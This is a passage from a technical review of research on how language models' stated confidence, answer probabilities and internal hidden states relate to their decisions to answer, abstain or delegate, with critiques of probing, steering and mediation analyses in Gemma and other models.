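Kumaran's later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, makes this comparison using a different kind of decision. The model answers a question and, in a separate run, rates its confidence in the answer. It then sees the question and its answer again and chooses between A, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, and B, which replaces it with "I don't know". This last prompt does not include the rating, so the rating cannot drive the choice.

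Kumaran calculated each signal's decision–truth gap, which is its AUROC for abstention minus its AUROC for correctness on the same answers. The table gives the results for four models that answered without reasoning, on SimpleQA and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. Each cell lists the AUROC for correctness, then the AUROC for abstention.

| Model and test | Stated confidence, labels | Stated confidence, 0–100 | Answer probability |
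|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.52 / 0.80 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.66 / 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.79 / 0.82 |
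| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.66 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.67 |
| Average | 0.59 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.73 |

Stated confidence had a positive gap in nearly every case. The gap averaged +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, test, prompt wording and rating format, including those with reasoning models. Many of these combinations share a model and a test, so they are not 46 independent results. The average gap for answer probability was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it was +0.015 in the models that did not reason. On SimpleQA, though, the gap for answer probability reached +0.14 for Gemma 3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

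On average, labels and answer probability predicted abstention almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.73. Labels did better in five of the eight rows and worse in two. The gaps differ mainly because labels predicted correctness less well, with an AUROC of only 0.59. A large gap therefore doesn't mean that stated confidence better predicts what a model will do. It does count against the thermometer explanation, because labels were no worse at predicting abstention even though they were worse at predicting correctness.

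Rating format also matters. For Qwen 3, the 0–100 ratings predicted abstention far better than the labels did, while for Gemma 4 the labels were much better. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave 98.6% of its answers a rating of 100, so its ratings varied too little to predict much. Using the better format for each model would match or beat answer probability in all eight rows, but an observer would first have to find out which format is better.

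When Kumaran removed the prompt's appeal to caution, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gaps stayed much the same. A small change in wording can therefore shift a model's effective threshold substantially without changing which signals predict its decisions.

### Why an ordinary estimate of correctness also produces a gap

A signal can have a positive decision–truth gap even if it is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, both perfectly calibrated. It submits every answer at 0.9 and withholds the rest.

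Every submitted answer has higher confidence than every withheld one, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. Out of 100 answers at each confidence level, 90 are right at 0.9 and 60 are right at 0.6. The higher confidence level therefore accounts for 60% of the 150 right answers and 20% of the 50 wrong ones. A random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the two tie with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. Counting ties as half, the AUROC for correctness is 0.70, which is 0.30 lower than the AUROC for abstention.

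The gap arises because the model's decision depends directly on its confidence, while whether its answer is correct also depends on facts the model doesn't know. The gap shrinks if the model follows its threshold less strictly. So a gap of +0.16 might mean that stated confidence reflects something besides an estimate of correctness, or only that the model acts on the estimate it states.

Kumaran describes two accounts of stated confidence. In the first, it is a noisy reading of an internal estimate of correctness, $z_T$. In the second, it is the sum of $z_T$ and a separate inclination to commit, $z_D$, which is unrelated to correctness. In both, the model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold.

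### Removing what the two signals share

To separate the accounts, Kumaran used answer probability as a stand-in for $z_T$, because it was the best available predictor of correctness. The test fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from answer probability and subtracts the prediction:

$$r = \text{stated confidence} - (a + b \cdot \text{answer probability})$$

The residual $r$ is the part of stated confidence that answer probability does not explain. If it is only noise, it should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If it contains further evidence about correctness, it should predict both. If it reflects the model's inclination to answer, it should predict abstention but not correctness.

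The results matched the last of these. The part of the labels not shared with answer probability had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49, about chance, for correctness. The part of answer probability not shared with the labels predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69). The test found no reliable difference in how well these two residuals predicted abstention (p = 0.23).

The 0.49 is less informative than it looks, because models use only a few of the ten labels and many answers share one. Among answers with the same label, subtraction gives the lowest residual to the answer with the highest answer probability, which reverses a ranking that predicted correctness well. Gemma 4's numeric ratings on MMLU-Pro are an extreme example, because nearly all of them are 100. Their residual had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness and 0.177 for abstention, close to 1 minus the AUROCs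 of answer probability (0.79 and 0.82). The same effect probably lowers both results for the labels, so the true figure for abstention may be above 0.64. It also means that an AUROC below 0.5 for correctness is not evidence that models rate their wrong answers more highly.

A second analysis avoids this problem. Kumaran fitted regressions with all three signals as predictors and measured the share of the explained variation that each one alone accounted for. For correctness, the stated measures contributed a median of about 2%, while answer probability contributed 42% to 87%. For abstention, the signals overlapped much more. The stronger of the two stated measures contributed a median of 34%, and answer probability contributed 11%. Stated confidence therefore adds much more to a prediction of abstention than to a prediction of correctness.

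This supports the second account, but the first can produce the same pattern. Under the first account, the residual would be unrelated to abstention only if the noise affected the rating and not the decision. If the model decides by comparing its noisy confidence with a threshold, as both accounts assume, the noise affects the decision too. A model that overrated an answer because of noise would state high confidence and also submit the answer. The residual would then predict abstention but not correctness, just as it would if it reflected an inclination to commit.

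The residual test shows that stated confidence and the decision to answer or hold back share something that answer probability lacks and that has little to do with being right. It might be a disposition to stand by answers or a mistaken belief that they are correct, and the shared-state picture is compatible with either. The difference matters for improving the model, because better self-evaluation would correct a mistaken belief but might leave the disposition unchanged.

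### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on. The tests also included hard questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions with free-text answers. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 Think on Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly all its ratings were at the top of the scale. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-oss-120B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.77 for correctness and 0.96 for abstention.

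Answer probability was available for seven combinations, and in most of them it barely predicted abstention. On the SuperGPQA questions, Qwen's answer probability had an AUROC of 0.52 for abstention, compared with about 0.90 for its stated confidence. In the median case, stated confidence alone accounted for 96% of the abstention that the two signals explained together. Gemini 3 Flash on SimpleQA was an exception, with an AUROC a little under 0.7 for both signals.

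However, the comparison is uneven because answer probability means something different after a model has reasoned. A model that answers directly chooses as it produces the answer token, so the probabilities of the options reflect how close the choice was. A reasoning model has usually chosen its answer during its written reasoning, and the final token only repeats it. That token's probability can therefore be close to 1 even if the model was undecided for much of its reasoning.

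Kumaran tried to measure the probability earlier, by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asking for the model's current answer. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro this was still too late, because the average probability of the top option was already above 0.99. On SuperGPQA it was too early, because models had often not yet decided. The measure predicted correctness there at close to chance, so Kumaran measured at the end of the reasoning instead. Free-text answers have no fixed list of options to compare. A measure that covers the whole chain of reasoning might do better, but researchers have not agreed on one.

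Stated confidence has another advantage in these models because the prompts that ask for the rating and the decision both contain the model's reasoning. A sentence in that reasoning such as "I'm not sure about this date" could both lower the rating and lead the model to abstain. *Nudgeability* makes this plausible, since inserting sentences of this kind changed how often models delegated. Some of the agreement between rating and decision may therefore come from this shared text, and anyone who read it could also use it to predict the decision.

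A signal can also predict a model's decisions well even when those decisions are poor. Qwen 3 got only 8.8% of its answers right on Humanity's Last Exam, but it submitted about three quarters of all its answers. Its stated confidence predicted which answers it would withhold (AUROC 0.79) better than it predicted which were correct (0.62).

### The delegate game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that a model's choices are a better guide to its internal uncertainty than its self-reports. He borrowed the approach from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can decline a difficult test. In his delegate game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and its goal is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions and shows which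 ones the teammate got right, so the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy.

Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025. He used science questions from GPQA and factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Every model had first answered the questions in an ordinary test. For models that reveal token probabilities, he calculated the entropy of the answer options in that test:

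$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. It is closely related to answer probability but also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. If the chosen option has a probability of 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 when one other option has the rest and 1.11 when three others share it equally.

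Ackerman then measured the partial correlation between entropy and delegation, which is the correlation that remained after accounting for surface cues to difficulty, such as the question's topic, its length, and the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Most models delegated more when their entropy had been higher, and the partial correlation reached almost 0.5 in the best case. When Ackerman used correctness instead of entropy, it never exceeded 0.3. Models did worse in thinking mode, where their entropy was so low that it could explain little. Kumaran had the same measurement problem with reasoning models.

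For comparison, Ackerman asked the models to choose one of eight ranges for how confident they were of getting each question right. In most cases, entropy was more closely related to the choice to answer or delegate than to this stated confidence. The stated confidence depended more on surface cues.

This does not contradict Kumaran's result, because the two studies compare different relationships. Ackerman found that the uncertainty in a model's output was more strongly linked to the model's action than to its stated confidence. He did not report how strongly stated confidence was linked to action. Kumaran measured that link, and found that stated confidence was more strongly linked to action than to the truth.

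Both findings can hold in the same data. For example, output certainty could have a correlation of 0.45 with answering and 0.3 with stated confidence, while stated confidence has a correlation of 0.6 with answering. Ackerman would then find that actions reflect output certainty better than self-reports do, even though self-reports would be the better predictor of actions. GPT-4o's SimpleQA results in Kumaran's study come close to this pattern. Answer probability predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.84, and the numeric ratings predicted it equally well, although the rank correlation between answer probability and the labels was only 0.33.

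In the delegate game, much besides confidence also affected the decision. Several models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were especially inclined to answer for themselves. Some models relied on misleading cues. For example, some delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Across all models, almost 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were misleading. If a model used its confidence well, the team should do better than either member alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, with gains of 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

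### Does a shared format inflate the agreement?

In Kumaran's experiment, the rating and the decision are very similar tasks. Both prompts show the question, the options and the model's previous answer, and both ask for a brief verdict on that answer. For models that don't reason, the two prompts are identical up to the end of the answer, so the model's hidden states are too. These include the post-answer state, from which Kumaran could already decode the coming decision. Answer probability comes from a different task, in which the model chooses among options and has no earlier answer to judge. Stated confidence might therefore predict the decision partly because both depend on how the model reacts to seeing an answer labelled as its own.

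The other two studies used different formats:

| Study | Does the confidence prompt show the model's answer? | Does the decision prompt show it? | How does the model hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran, Daw and colleagues | yes | no | picks a fifth option |
| Kumaran | yes | yes | picks B instead of A |
| Ackerman | no | no | delegates instead of answering |

The first of these studies is the best evidence against the objection. Its models decided whether to abstain without seeing an earlier answer, and stated confidence still improved predictions of that decision for all four models. So a shared format cannot explain the whole link between stated confidence and action, though it could still explain why the link looks so strong in Kumaran's later study.

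When the option to abstain or delegate is listed among the answers, the format favours answer probability instead, because that option competes with the answers for probability. An answer with high probability leaves less for holding back, whether or not the model evaluates its confidence. Ackerman checked for this with a version of the game in which some of the models first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if they chose to answer. Their decisions still tended to follow entropy, but less closely, so competition between tokens may explain some of the link between entropy and delegation in the main game.

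Ackerman's self-reports also differ from Kumaran's ratings in timing, because his models predicted whether they would get a question right, while Kumaran's judged an answer they had already given. A model that has not yet answered has less to go on besides the question, which may be why Ackerman's models relied so much on surface cues in their self-reports.

None of the three studies varied the format while keeping the models and questions the same. An experiment could do this by asking for the model's confidence and for its decision to answer or hold back, each with and without the earlier answer shown. If stated confidence predicted the decision well only when both prompts showed the answer, much of the apparent link between them would come from the format.

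## Where does stated confidence come from inside the model, and what else does that state encode?

A model's stated confidence depends partly on its post-answer state, which forms before the model reads any request for a rating. The same state also predicts whether the model will call its answer wrong, change it or withhold it. In the most closely studied Gemma models, it predicts these actions much better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. The internal signal most closely tied to these actions may therefore be a readiness to commit to the answer rather than an estimate of its truth, although a poor estimate of truth would produce much the same results.

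### Computed on request or stored with the answer

A model could arrive at a confidence rating in two ways. It could work the rating out only when a prompt asks for it, by going back over the question and the answer. Or it could evaluate the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result in its hidden states, and look it up when asked for a rating. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues call these just-in-time computation and cached retrieval.

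The order of the text in their prompt makes it possible to test the two. The answer is followed by a newline, the instructions for the rating, and a colon, after which the model writes its rating. The hidden state at the newline, called the post-answer state, can't reflect the request for a rating, because the request comes later. If the rating depends on a confidence signal in that state, the model must have formed the signal without being asked.

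The researchers changed hidden states in Gemma 3 27B in three ways while it rated its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. They steered the states towards high or low confidence. They hid the answer by replacing its tokens with averages, which lowered the ratings to the lowest label, and then restored the original state at a single token and layer. Finally, they replaced the state at one token with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases, which removes information specific to the current answer.

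| Token | Steering | Restoring the state after hiding the answer | Replacing the state with an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token before the answer | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Post-answer token | moves the rating, most at layers 21–25 | partial recovery, most at layer 25 | partial disruption, most at layer 25 |
| Token after that | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Last token before the rating | moves the rating, most at layers 30–35 | nearly full recovery, after layer 30 | partial disruption, after layer 30 |

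Both hypotheses predict effects at the last token before the rating, because the model produces the rating there. Only the storage hypothesis predicts effects at the post-answer token, and it also predicts that they appear at earlier layers, as they did.

These three tests don't fully rule out the just-in-time hypothesis, because the post-answer state also holds information about the answer itself. Changing that state might change what the model later reads about the answer, and the model could then compute a rating from that when asked for one. To check this, the researchers moved the post-answer state from one question into a run on another. A state from a low-confidence case lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and a state from a high-confidence case raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Both shifts went beyond the disruption caused by swapping states between cases with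 similar confidence. The increase is especially hard to explain if the state holds only the content of the answer, because an answer to a different question should look wrong and lower the rating.

### How the signal reaches the rating

The researchers then traced how information reaches the rating by blocking attention, which stops a token from drawing on chosen earlier tokens. When they blocked attention from the last token before the rating to the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, the same share as when they blocked its attention to an irrelevant token. So the model doesn't compute the rating directly from the question and answer at that last token.

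With the ten-label prompt, however, blocking its attention to the post-answer token had no effect either. The researchers' explanation is that the signal can pass through the more than a hundred tokens of instructions in between. But those tokens could equally carry a new evaluation of the answer that the model makes while reading the request, so this version of the test can't distinguish between the hypotheses.

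A shorter prompt, which asks for a digit from 0 to 9, gave a clearer result. Blocking attention to the post-answer token now changed up to 21% of ratings, with the peak at layers 30–36, while blocking attention to the question and answer still had no more effect than the control. Stopping the post-answer token from attending to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, at layers 22–28. The order of these layers is consistent with a signal that passes from the answer to the post-answer token and then to the rating.

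Still, cutting the connection between the post-answer token and the rating left about four in five ratings unchanged. Each cut covered only 12 neighbouring layers, so the signal may have crossed at other layers or taken another route. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues describe storage as the dominant route, but not the only one. Their experiments are strong evidence that some of the rating is stored in advance, but they don't measure how much.

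The post-answer token played the same role with 0–100 ratings, on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. It also played this role in most of the tests on Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, but replacing the post-answer state with an average had no clear effect in that model, apparently because the written reasoning tokens hold the same information.

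### More than answer probability

The stored signal appears to be more than a record of how probable the answer was. In Gemma 3, the post-answer state at layer 40 explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10%. Those probabilities were still reasonable measures of confidence, since their average distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71).

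The hidden state has an advantage in this comparison because it contains 5,376 numbers and can encode the subject of the question and the wording of the answer, as well as any evaluation of that answer. The comparison shows that stated confidence reflects more than answer probability, but not that the rest is a judgement of the answer's quality.

The null result just before the answer bears on the same question. The model uses its state at that token to choose the first token of the answer. If a rating were a direct readout of the evidence behind the choice, changing this state should change the rating, and none of the three interventions did. A probe could also read little of the rating there, with an R² of about 0.2, compared with about 0.75 at the post-answer token. (That 0.75 and the 38% above come from different analyses, so each is only comparable with the other figure from its own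 analysis.)

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues take this as support for a second-order account, in which the model evaluates its answer separately from producing it. The null result shows that the rating doesn't come from the state that produced the answer. It doesn't show whether the evaluation uses different knowledge, because the model can retrieve the same facts again at later tokens.

The results differ for multiple-choice questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues probed Gemma 3 at the last token before its answer, when it had read four options but not yet chosen one. The state there explained 39% of the variation in the confidence the model later stated and 58% of the variation in its calibrated answer probability. At the end of the question, before the options, both figures were close to zero. The model can evaluate listed options before it answers, but with an open question it has no written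 candidate to evaluate until it produces one. The timing of the confidence signal therefore seems to depend on when the model has a candidate answer to evaluate.

This also shows that both confidence measures can be read from a single state, although they are largely different signals. Adding the hidden state to answer probability raised the explained variation in stated confidence by 27 percentage points, so answer probability alone explained only about 12%. A vector with thousands of numbers can hold two separate signals, so the result is compatible with both the shared-state and the separate-states picture.

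### Does the state register errors?

A purely first-order account of confidence rules out error detection, so Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested whether the model's internal state after answering supports it. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and rated its confidence. It then judged each answer with a yes or no in a new prompt and answered again, which raised its accuracy to 79.2%.

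Gemma output "yes" for 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers trained a probe on the post-answer state to predict this yes-or-no judgement. They compared the probe with simpler predictors, including whether the answer was right. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Predictor | All answers | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.665 | 0.530 |
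| Stated confidence | 0.800 | 0.703 |
| Whether the answer was right | 0.843 | – |
| All of these together | 0.908 | 0.715 |
| Probe on the post-answer state | 0.986 | 0.958 |

The probe read the model's state at the newline, before the instruction to check the answer, so the model had mostly formed its judgement before it was asked for one. Part of the probe's advantage comes from being trained on the outcome it predicts. A classifier given only word frequencies and lengths reached 0.564, so the probe did not depend on superficial features of the text. Among wrong answers, token probability was close to chance and stated confidence did much better, as a second-order account predicts.

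Gemma's internal state, as read by the probe, also predicted whether it would change an answer more accurately than its statements about that answer did. Gemma changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just endorsed, and the probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the available behavioural measures.

Predicting whether a new answer would be right was harder. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, about a third became correct. The probe separated these from the ones that stayed wrong with an AUROC of 0.614, while the behavioural measures did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that the state encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error, but an AUROC of 0.614 is weak evidence for that. The AUROC was somewhat higher for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.679), and it reached 0.862 for Gemma on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

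### Restoring error detection

To find out whether the model uses the post-answer state when it checks an answer, the researchers repeated the hide-and-restore test on 1,000 questions. They measured error detection with d′, which compares how often the model says yes to right and to wrong answers:

$$d' = z(\Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{right})) - z(\Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong}))$$

Here $z$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means that the model says yes equally often to both. Hiding the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the post-answer state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the state at the answer's last token, at layer 15, recovered all of it. Restoring the state at the token after the newline had no effect, although a probe could read the coming judgement there too.

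Replacing the post-answer state with an average, by contrast, left error detection intact. Replacing the state at the answer's last token severely disrupted error detection in the early and middle layers. Replacing both did more damage, with a d′ of 0.31 at layer 27, compared with 0.82 when only the last token's state was replaced. The model can therefore use the post-answer state to detect errors but doesn't need it, because the last answer token carries much of the same information, which is the kind of redundancy Barez and colleagues warned about. The confidence rating did worsen when only the post-answer state was replaced, so it may depend on that state more than the yes-or-no judgement does.

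Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, except that hiding its answers reduced d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83. Even then, it could detect many errors, presumably by estimating from the question alone how likely it was to be wrong. Some of what looks like checking an answer is therefore an estimate of the question's difficulty.

### The decision is readable before the model is asked to decide

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* applies the same method to the choice between submitting and withholding an answer. Kumaran trained two probes on the post-answer state of Gemma 4 31B, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA. The probe predicting whether the answer was correct levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.66, while the probe predicting whether the model would later submit the answer reached 0.94 at layer 38. Combining answer probability with stated confidence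 in both formats predicted the submission decision with an AUROC of about 0.82.

The model had not yet seen the prompt that offered it the choice. Results were similar in Gemma 3 27B, where the probe scored 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness. The three confidence measures together scored only 0.65 for the decision, so most of the information the probe detected about it was missing from the model's ratings and answer probabilities.

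As a control, Kumaran probed Gemma 4 at the last token of the question and got an AUROC of 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. He concludes that the decision signal emerges largely after the model has committed to an answer. The control doesn't establish this, because that token comes before both the options and the answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that Gemma 3's confidence could be decoded once the model had processed the options, and the decision may become decodable at that point too. A probe at the last token before the answer would show whether it does.

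Kumaran took the post-answer states from a run in which the model reread its answer after the words "Your previous answer". That label could prompt the model to evaluate the answer. The signal exists before the request for a decision, but we can't tell from these data whether it exists when the model first answers.

### Two clusters and two directions

Kumaran also projected each hidden state onto the direction the decision probe had learned. In Gemma 4, the projections formed two clusters about three standard deviations apart. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model withheld. He describes the signal as nearly categorical, closer to a choice already made than to a graded level of confidence.

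The clusters may be less distinct than they look. Kumaran calculated the AUROCs on answers held out from the probe's training, but he does not say that the projections were held out too. With thousands of numbers in each state and only 2,000 answers, a probe can separate its own training cases almost perfectly, which by itself would produce two clusters of the right sizes. If the signal follows a bell curve in each group, a held-out AUROC of 0.94 corresponds to a separation of about 2.2 standard deviations, which is large but still leaves considerable overlap.

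The directions for the decision and for correctness were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01 in Gemma 4 and −0.025 in Gemma 3. As with the directions that Miao and Ungar compared, a cosine near zero is weak evidence by itself. It is also expected given Gemma 4's behaviour. The model withheld 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones, so its decisions were almost unrelated to correctness, and a direction that predicts those decisions well could hardly predict correctness too.

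### Readiness to commit, or a poor estimate of truth?

A model that decided purely by estimating its chance of being right could also produce a difference like the one between 0.94 and 0.66, so this difference alone does not show that the state encodes commitment. The same is true of the decision–truth gap.

Gemma 4's hidden state contained a usable estimate of whether its answers were correct, but its decisions to abstain made little use of that estimate. The correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.66. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, withholding the 15.3% of answers it rated lowest would have removed about 23% of the wrong answers and 9% of the right ones. Gemma 4 actually withheld 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones.

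The decisions followed a signal that Kumaran calls "commit-readiness", the model's disposition to stand behind its answer. On this view, stated confidence partly reports that disposition. It predicts decisions better than correctness because decisions also depend on the disposition, which is only weakly related to whether the answer is correct.

The pre-answer probes in Gemma 3 support the same conclusion. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that any information about correctness in the hidden state, beyond what the two confidence measures captured, did not help predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). They conclude that confidence, rather than privileged access to whether the answer is right, drives the decision to abstain. But the hidden state predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, so there was little leftover information for the test to find.

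Gemma 3 may also favour its own answers. On 1,929 trivia questions, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues showed it plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o and labelled as a candidate's. It accepted 31% of these, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers. A bias towards its own answers would explain the difference, but so would the fact that the wrong answers a model gives are the ones it is likely to judge correct.

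That second explanation applies to commit-readiness in general. Like Kumaran's residual test, the decoding results can't distinguish a disposition to commit from a mistaken belief that certain wrong answers are right.

How closely the state tracks correctness also varies with the task. On the trivia questions, Gemma 3 said no to about 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones, so these judgements, which its post-answer state predicted, were clearly related to correctness. Gemma 4's decisions on SimpleQA were not clearly related to correctness. The two experiments differ in their questions, format and the choice the model made, and any of these differences might be the reason.

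Even a probe trained on correctness may pick up something other than truth. *Not One Belief* fits a probe to predict whether a model's first answer is right, then freezes it and applies it again after the user sends another message. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong trivia answers that stayed wrong when the user asked it to answer again, yet the probe's score for these answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.38 on average. It rose about as much for the 67 answers that the model repeated word for word. The score also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it. The paper concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth.

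Some of that rise comes from how the probe was built. A probe gives very low scores to the wrong answers it was trained on, so almost any change in the hidden state will raise those scores. On questions the probe had not seen, the average rise was still 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 in Llama-3-8B. The effect did not hold up in the other four models, and in three of them the score fell when the user just asked again. The finding is also correlational, since the study did not intervene on the hidden states. This finding is a reason to check in each model whether a probe presented as a truth detector still tracks the truth after the model has had a chance to stand by its answer.

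## What happens to the action when the internal signal is changed?

In different experiments, pushing a model's hidden states along a direction associated with confidence changes how often it abstains, delegates, or rechecks its answer. It is less clear what these directions represent. In the experiment with the largest effect on abstention, the direction partly reflects how close the model already was to abstaining. None of the experiments tests whether the confidence number a model writes affects what it does next.

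### Steering abstention in Gemma 3

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B in the version of their multiple-choice task that lists abstaining as a fifth option. They built the direction from hidden states at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to output a number from 1 to 5. For each question they calculated a margin,

$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

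where $C$ is an option's rescaled probability. They then subtracted the average hidden state for 25 low-margin questions from the average for 25 high-margin questions. In the high-margin group, the chosen answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the low-margin group the figures were 0.29 and 0.27, so the model had only just chosen to answer.

The researchers added this direction at the same token on 500 other questions, one layer at a time. The added vector was small, between 1.5% and 6% of the length of a typical hidden state at that layer. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These opposite effects would be unlikely if steering merely disrupted the model.

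Steering Gemma towards high confidence made it answer many more questions, but not very selectively. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 53.7% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. If steering mainly changed whether Gemma answered, and not which answer it chose, then it was right on about 51% of the additional questions.

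### Did steering change confidence or the decision rule?

Steering could reduce abstention by making the model more confident in its answer, or by making it require less confidence before it answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tried to separate these with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through some intermediate quantity. They used two such quantities, or mediators:

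$$M_1 = \Delta \max_{i \le 4} C_i - \Delta C_{\text{abstain}}$$

$$M_2 = \sigma(\alpha_s + \beta_s C_{\max}) - \sigma(\alpha_b + \beta_b C_{\max})$$

$M_1$ is the shift in probability from abstaining to the best answer, compared with the same question without steering. $M_2$ represents a change in the decision rule, measured by comparing a curve fitted to steered runs with one fitted to unsteered runs. Each curve gives the chance of abstaining when the best answer has probability $C_{\max}$. The researchers attributed 67% of the effect to $M_1$ and 26% to $M_2$, and concluded that steering works mainly by shifting confidence.

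This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because $M_1$ is almost the same thing as the outcome. Rearranging its terms gives

$$M_1 = m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Gemma used greedy decoding, so it always output the most probable option and abstained exactly when $m_{\text{steered}}$ was below zero. Rescaling by a temperature doesn't affect this, because it preserves the order of the options within a question. For a question with a known starting margin, $M_1$ therefore determines whether the model abstains. Any intervention that changes abstention must change $M_1$, whether or not it changes the model's confidence.

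For example, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 without steering, and abstaining had 0.25. Suppose an intervention only makes the model more likely to output "5", raising the probability of abstaining to 0.45. The probabilities of the four answers fall in proportion, so the best answer drops to 0.27. The model now abstains, and $M_1$ is (0.27 − 0.37) − (0.45 − 0.25) = −0.30. This would count as a shift in confidence in the analysis, although the relative probabilities of the four answers have not changed.

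A better mediator would be the best answer's share of the probability given to the four real answers. In the example this share is 0.49 both before and after the intervention, so a greater inclination to abstain would not count as lower confidence. The researchers rescaled the probabilities this way when they compared the model's answers across rounds of the experiment, but not in the mediation analysis.

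$M_2$ has a related flaw, because the researchers fitted its curves to the same abstention decisions it then helps explain. In the example, the best answer's probability falls as the model becomes more inclined to abstain. Part of a change in the decision rule could therefore look like movement along an unchanged curve.

The two mediators together account for 93% of the effect, but this doesn't mean that only 7% is left over. The estimated direct effect, which passes through neither mediator, is −0.32 out of a total of −0.82, or 39%. The shares add up to 132% because, as the paper acknowledges, effects in a logistic model don't necessarily sum to the total.

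The researchers repeated the analysis with question difficulty as a control, and the share for $M_1$ was 71%. This answers the objection that models might both respond more to steering and abstain less on easy questions. The control doesn't address the overlap between the mediator and the outcome.

The steering direction has the same ambiguity as the mediator, because the high-margin and low-margin groups differed both in the probability of the best answer, by 0.35, and in the probability of abstaining, by 0.15. The direction could represent confidence in the answer, an inclination to abstain, or a mixture. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues chose states from the round in which the model could abstain because a steering direction usually works best in the setting it came from. A direction from the earlier round, in which the model could not abstain, would have been a cleaner test of whether confidence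 drives the decision.

The experiment still shows that Gemma's choice depends causally on its hidden state well before the output. Moving that state along the line from near-abstentions to firm answers was enough to change what the model did, and the effect peaked at layer 31 of 62.

### Separating stated confidence from answer probability in Gemma 4

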